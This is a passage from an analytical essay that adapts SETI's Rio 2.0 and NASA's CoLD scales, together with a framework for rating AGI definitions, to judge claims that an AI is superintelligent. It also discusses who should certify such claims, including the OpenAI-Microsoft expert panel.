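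## Rating the claim and deciding who certifies it

A trial in 200 school districts would take two years, but people have to judge an announcement on the day they hear it. Astronomers have the same problem with reports of alien life, and have developed scales for rating a report immediately and revising the rating as evidence comes in. Anyone who borrows these scales for superintelligence also has to decide whose definition to use and who makes the final decision.

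### Scales for reports of alien life

Iván Almár and Jill Tarter, who worked on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), proposed the Rio scale in 2000. The SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics adopted it in 2003, according to the SETI League, a group of SETI enthusiasts. In the University of St Andrews' *How can you tell if that ET story is real?*, Tarter says such a scale should convey "both the significance and credibility" of a claimed detection.

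A 2018 revision, Rio 2.0, multiplies the two:

R = Q × δ

Q, from 0 to 10, is how much the discovery would matter if it were genuine. Users work it out from the distance of the source, the prospects for communication, and whether the senders know about humanity. δ is the probability that the discovery is genuine. To estimate it, users give up to 10 points each for how likely it is that the phenomenon is real (A), that it isn't an instrument fault (B), and that it isn't natural or human-made (C). Then

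J = A + B + C − 20

δ = 10^((J − 10)/2)

so two more points make a report ten times as credible.

Suppose one observatory picks up a few odd radio pulses from a star 50 light years away. Q is 2, because the star is fairly close but no communication is taking place. The pulses almost certainly happened, and more than once (A = 8). Experts on the telescope think there is an even chance of a fault (B = 9), and a rare natural phenomenon could explain the pulses (C = 4). J is therefore 1, and the chance of aliens is about 1 in 32,000. J rises to 6 if a second observatory confirms the pulses, the experts put the chance of a fault below 10%, and no known natural or human source fits. The chance of aliens is then 1%, and R is 0.02.

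The astronomers who revised the scale want press releases to include the discoverers' own score and at least one from an independent team. When they scored fictional signals with the new version, they mostly agreed, but they had all helped write it, so this is weak evidence that outsiders would agree. The original scale had also fallen out of use among SETI researchers, so a good scale may have little effect if nobody has to use it.

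NASA scientists published a different kind of scale in 2021 for reports of any life, including microbes. It is called CoLD, for Confidence of Life Detection, and has seven steps. If a rover on Mars detected methane, for example, scientists would have to:

1. detect the possible sign of life;
2. rule out contamination, such as methane that the rover brought from Earth;
3. show that life could produce the sign in that environment;
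4. rule out known non-living sources, such as reactions between rock and water;
5. find a second, independent sign of life;
6. rule out other explanations that scientists have proposed since the announcement;
7. make follow-up observations that confirm how life there should behave.

### The November claim, scored twice

Begoli and Sadovnik published "What Can AI Researchers Learn From Alien Hunters?" in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2024. Aliman and Kester summarize its main recommendation as using insights from SETI to assess claims of general AI more rigorously. They themselves borrowed SETI's speculations about what advanced civilizations can do. SETI's rating scales may be more useful, because people can apply them on the day of an announcement without requiring a machine to create a universe.

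Rio 2.0 lets users multiply probabilities directly when they can estimate them. The November claim also has three parts, which the table lists with invented but plausible figures. The first column is for someone who reached Musk's conclusion on 20 November, the day of Alpöge's note. Musk posted two days later, after the main checks.

| | 20 November | After the proof was checked |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is proved | 30% | nearly 100% |
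| If so, Claude supplied the decisive ideas | 50% | 50% |
| If so, Claude is superintelligent | 1% | 1% |
| δ | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| J | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| R, if Q is 10 | 0.015 | 0.05 |

The 30% reflects that almost all such proofs are wrong, though few come with Lean code. The 1% is low because Claude Fable 5.2 fell short on most of its freelance projects. Using 10% instead of 1% would multiply δ and R by ten, and R would still end at only 0.5.

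Checking the proof made the claim of superintelligence about three times as credible. More checking can't raise its credibility much further, because the first probability is already close to 100%. Evidence about Claude's other abilities could raise it far more. If that evidence raised the 1% to 50%, R would go from 0.05 to 2.5. The theorem itself went from a J of 9 to 10, the level at which Rio 2.0 recommends the front page of every major newspaper. An editor was therefore right to put the theorem on the front page, but the claim of superintelligence didn't belong there.

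The claim was at step 1 of the CoLD scale on 20 November. If "contamination" means only a faked proof, the checks raised the claim to step 3, since a superintelligence could prove a theorem. It goes no higher because a system that is superhuman only at mathematics could also have proved the theorem. If contamination includes human help, the claim is still at step 1, because nobody has measured Alpöge's contribution.

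Some of Rio 2.0 doesn't carry over to AI. A chatbot is on Earth, already talks to us and was trained on a great deal of text about humanity, so it would get the full 10 points for importance. Even ELIZA would get 8. Users of the scale also give points based on what the instrument's builders think of the signal. Telescope builders rarely have a financial interest in whether a signal is alien, but the people who know an AI model best usually work for the company that sells it.

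Users deduct a point, which makes a report about a third as credible, if the people reporting the phenomenon had predicted that it would indicate aliens. This rule also works very well for claims of superintelligence. If EconoTimes reported Musk correctly, he chose the Riemann hypothesis as a test of superintelligence and then announced that AI had passed, so his claim would lose a point.

The scales also rely on people agreeing about what they are looking for. Whether a radio signal comes from aliens doesn't depend on how anyone defines "alien", but whether Claude is superintelligent depends partly on how people define superintelligence. Two careful people could therefore agree on all the evidence and still give the claim very different scores.

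### Rating the definitions

Aguilera Briones deals with this problem by rating definitions of AGI instead of AI systems. The method is called DAF-AGI, short for Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI. A user rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- **Testable:** competent people could agree on whether a system meets it.
- **Broad:** it requires ability in many different fields, and nobody can pick the fields after seeing the results.
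- **Clear on autonomy:** it specifies whether the system must act on its own or may rely on prompts.
- **Clear on the baseline:** it specifies the people or standard to compare the system with.
- **Stable:** results from different years remain comparable.

There is no total score, because a total could hide a serious weakness.

Aguilera Briones then tested one typical claim against several definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks.

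| Definition | Testable | Broad | Autonomy | Baseline | Stable | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at most cognitive tasks | partial | low | low | low | low | can pass |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | undecided |
| DeepMind's 2023 grid | partial | high | high | partial | partial | fails |
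| Psychometric score | high | high | partial | high | partial | fails |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | high | high | partial | high | partial | fails |

The same systems can pass or fail depending on the definition. The phrase "well-educated adult" also makes the claim seem somewhat more credible than it should. It sounds like the psychometric standard, which requires matching that adult across the whole range of abilities, but the claim covers only "many" tasks, which its author can choose.

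The table supports the conclusion that the easiest definition to meet is also the worst, but less strongly than it appears to. Aguilera Briones assembled the definition in the first row from common phrases, and nobody in particular had proposed it. It was written as an example of vagueness, so its low marks are unsurprising. A serious attempt to define AGI by performance would specify the tasks and the people, and might get much better marks.

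The failing verdict on learning efficiency is also out of date, because it relied on 2025 scores on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the newest version, which uses video games without instructions, and 99.9% when the testers used software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. The test's organizers warn that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, but poor scores on these puzzles are no longer enough to conclude that a system fails Chollet's definition.

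The other half of DAF-AGI audits the people behind a definition. The user records who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the verdict, and who may change the definition. A definition can be right even when the people behind it have an interest in the outcome. Aguilera Briones compares such a definition to a safety standard written by the company it regulates, which people should distrust even if the technical content is good.

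An audit of Musk's claim would be short because he supplied the definition, applied it himself and can change it whenever he likes. He also owns an AI company, and nobody can appeal his decision. AI companies handle their safety thresholds better, though they still certify themselves. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company publishes its reasons for changing its thresholds. Anthropic also keeps a public record of changes and says it aims for independent outside review.

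These questions matter most to people who have to accept a definition they didn't write. Aguilera Briones gives the example of Latin America, where the 19 countries in one regional index produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of its investment in AI. They therefore mostly adopt other people's definitions. Such a government can still employ a few experts to dispute a foreign definition, which is much cheaper than building its own AI industry.

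Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, devised the criteria and did all the scoring, and says the result is not a validation. Aguilera Briones also discloses that the conclusion about governments fits their wider research programme. The paper includes rules for assigning each mark, so other people could test how much the results depend on the scorer. Ten people could separately rate the same five definitions in an afternoon. If they often disagreed about when to give "partial" or "high", the table would mainly show one person's opinion.

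### The panel that was to verify AGI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the terms gave it rights only to technology that came before AGI and let OpenAI decide when AGI had arrived. A great deal of money therefore depended on how AGI was defined. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a 2023 agreement that reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition measures profit rather than ability, so it would include a sufficiently profitable photo editor and exclude a machine that could do everything but made no money.

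In October 2025 the companies took the final decision away from OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) announced that if it declared AGI, an "independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration. The agreement explicitly tied two things to the panel's verdict:

- OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

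Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided, even for models built after AGI.

The panel could only respond to a declaration. If OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet, the panel would have had nothing to verify.

The companies published almost nothing about how the panel would work. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* points out that they gave no definition of AGI, no criteria and no names. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and process were unchanged, but outsiders learned little from this because they had never seen the definition.

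Two months later the panel lost most of its importance. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence also became non-exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies, and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) reads the wording the same way. Aguilera Briones notes more cautiously that the public terms don't show whether the panel still has any function. It is unclear whether the companies ever appointed anyone to it.

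Axios reported that Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that OpenAI had reached AGI. This would have been a natural claim for the panel to assess, but Brockman was giving a personal opinion, not making a formal declaration, and under the April terms neither company had much reason to ask for a verdict.

### Why a certifier should be independent

The October 2025 agreement shows how complicated conflicts of interest can be. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue. For every $10 billion of revenue, a verdict of "AGI" could have saved OpenAI $2 billion and cost Microsoft the same. That gave Microsoft a reason to challenge a false verdict, but it also owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. If verified AGI had raised OpenAI's value by 2%, Microsoft would have gained $2.7 billion. Both companies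 could therefore have profited from a false verdict, at the expense of whoever bought the shares.

Since the April amendment, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on a verdict about AGI, but such a verdict could still sway investors. OpenAI filed to go public in June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*), and a company selling shares benefits when people believe it has built something unprecedented.

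The best argument for independent certifiers is how the Riemann proof was checked. If Anthropic alone had run the checks, many mathematicians would have waited instead of accepting the result within a day. A claim of superintelligence is much harder to check, so it needs disinterested certifiers even more, but no public authority certifies such claims. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government's review of new models is voluntary and is not a form of approval, and that Europe has no check before release.

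Independent certifiers would face serious obstacles, beginning with limited access to the models. The AGI Society, which runs conferences and a journal about AGI, compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests, but it had to rely on published results. For the imitation game, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It also noticed that a stronger internal model, not Astra, had produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. That distinction is easy to miss, and outsiders can make it only if the company discloses which model it used.

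Rival companies would understand the systems better, but they are unlikely to be given unrestricted access and have their own reasons to want a particular answer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article on an investment news site, reports that the two companies negotiated an agreement to test each other's models, but it collapsed after reaching the contract stage.

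A certifier also needs expertise that is found mostly inside the companies. Astra's two scores on the video games, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from the same model with different software around it. A panel that didn't know about the better software would have badly underestimated Astra. But a panel that lets the company set everything up may not notice hidden help. The company could instead propose a setup, and the panel could inspect it, run the test itself, and publish the scores with and without the company's setup.

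Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends combining companies' own tests with tests by qualified outsiders and by governments, and making government tests compulsory for the most advanced models. It also recommends that governments learn from the industry's existing practices but keep authority over the requirements. Microsoft has an interest in how governments regulate it and OpenAI. The proposal is about safety, but officials who had the staff and secure computers to test whether a model was dangerous could also use them to test how capable it was.

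The hardest problem is deciding who pays the certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to rate their mortgage investments and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the rating. The agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later collapsed. An AI company could shop for a certifier in the same way. It would be safer if several companies paid into a common fund and someone else chose the certifying panel. Panel members would need to publish their reasons so that others could challenge them. They would also need to sell any shares in AI companies, which might exclude many of the best-qualified people.

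The panel would also need to publish every refusal. Otherwise a company could keep submitting inadequate models until one got a certificate by mistake, and nobody would know about the earlier attempts.

Judged by the five requirements, none of these proposals can replace a test of the system itself:

| Framework | Tasks and baseline explicit | Range above the best humans | Hard to fake | Repeatable by outsiders | Can come out either way |
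|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio and CoLD, adapted to AI | no, users have to supply them | none of their own | no harder than the evidence they rate | yes, though scores may differ | yes |
| DAF-AGI | no, but it exposes definitions that leave them out | none of its own | partly, since scorers must give reasons | yes, but other scorers have yet to try | yes, about definitions |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's panel | not publicly | unknown | unknown | no | only if OpenAI declared AGI |

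The panel did worst because so much of it was secret. Its members might have been excellent judges, but outsiders would have had to take their verdict on trust. An adapted Rio score is much cruder, but anyone who disagrees with the 1% in the November example can see exactly where to change it.
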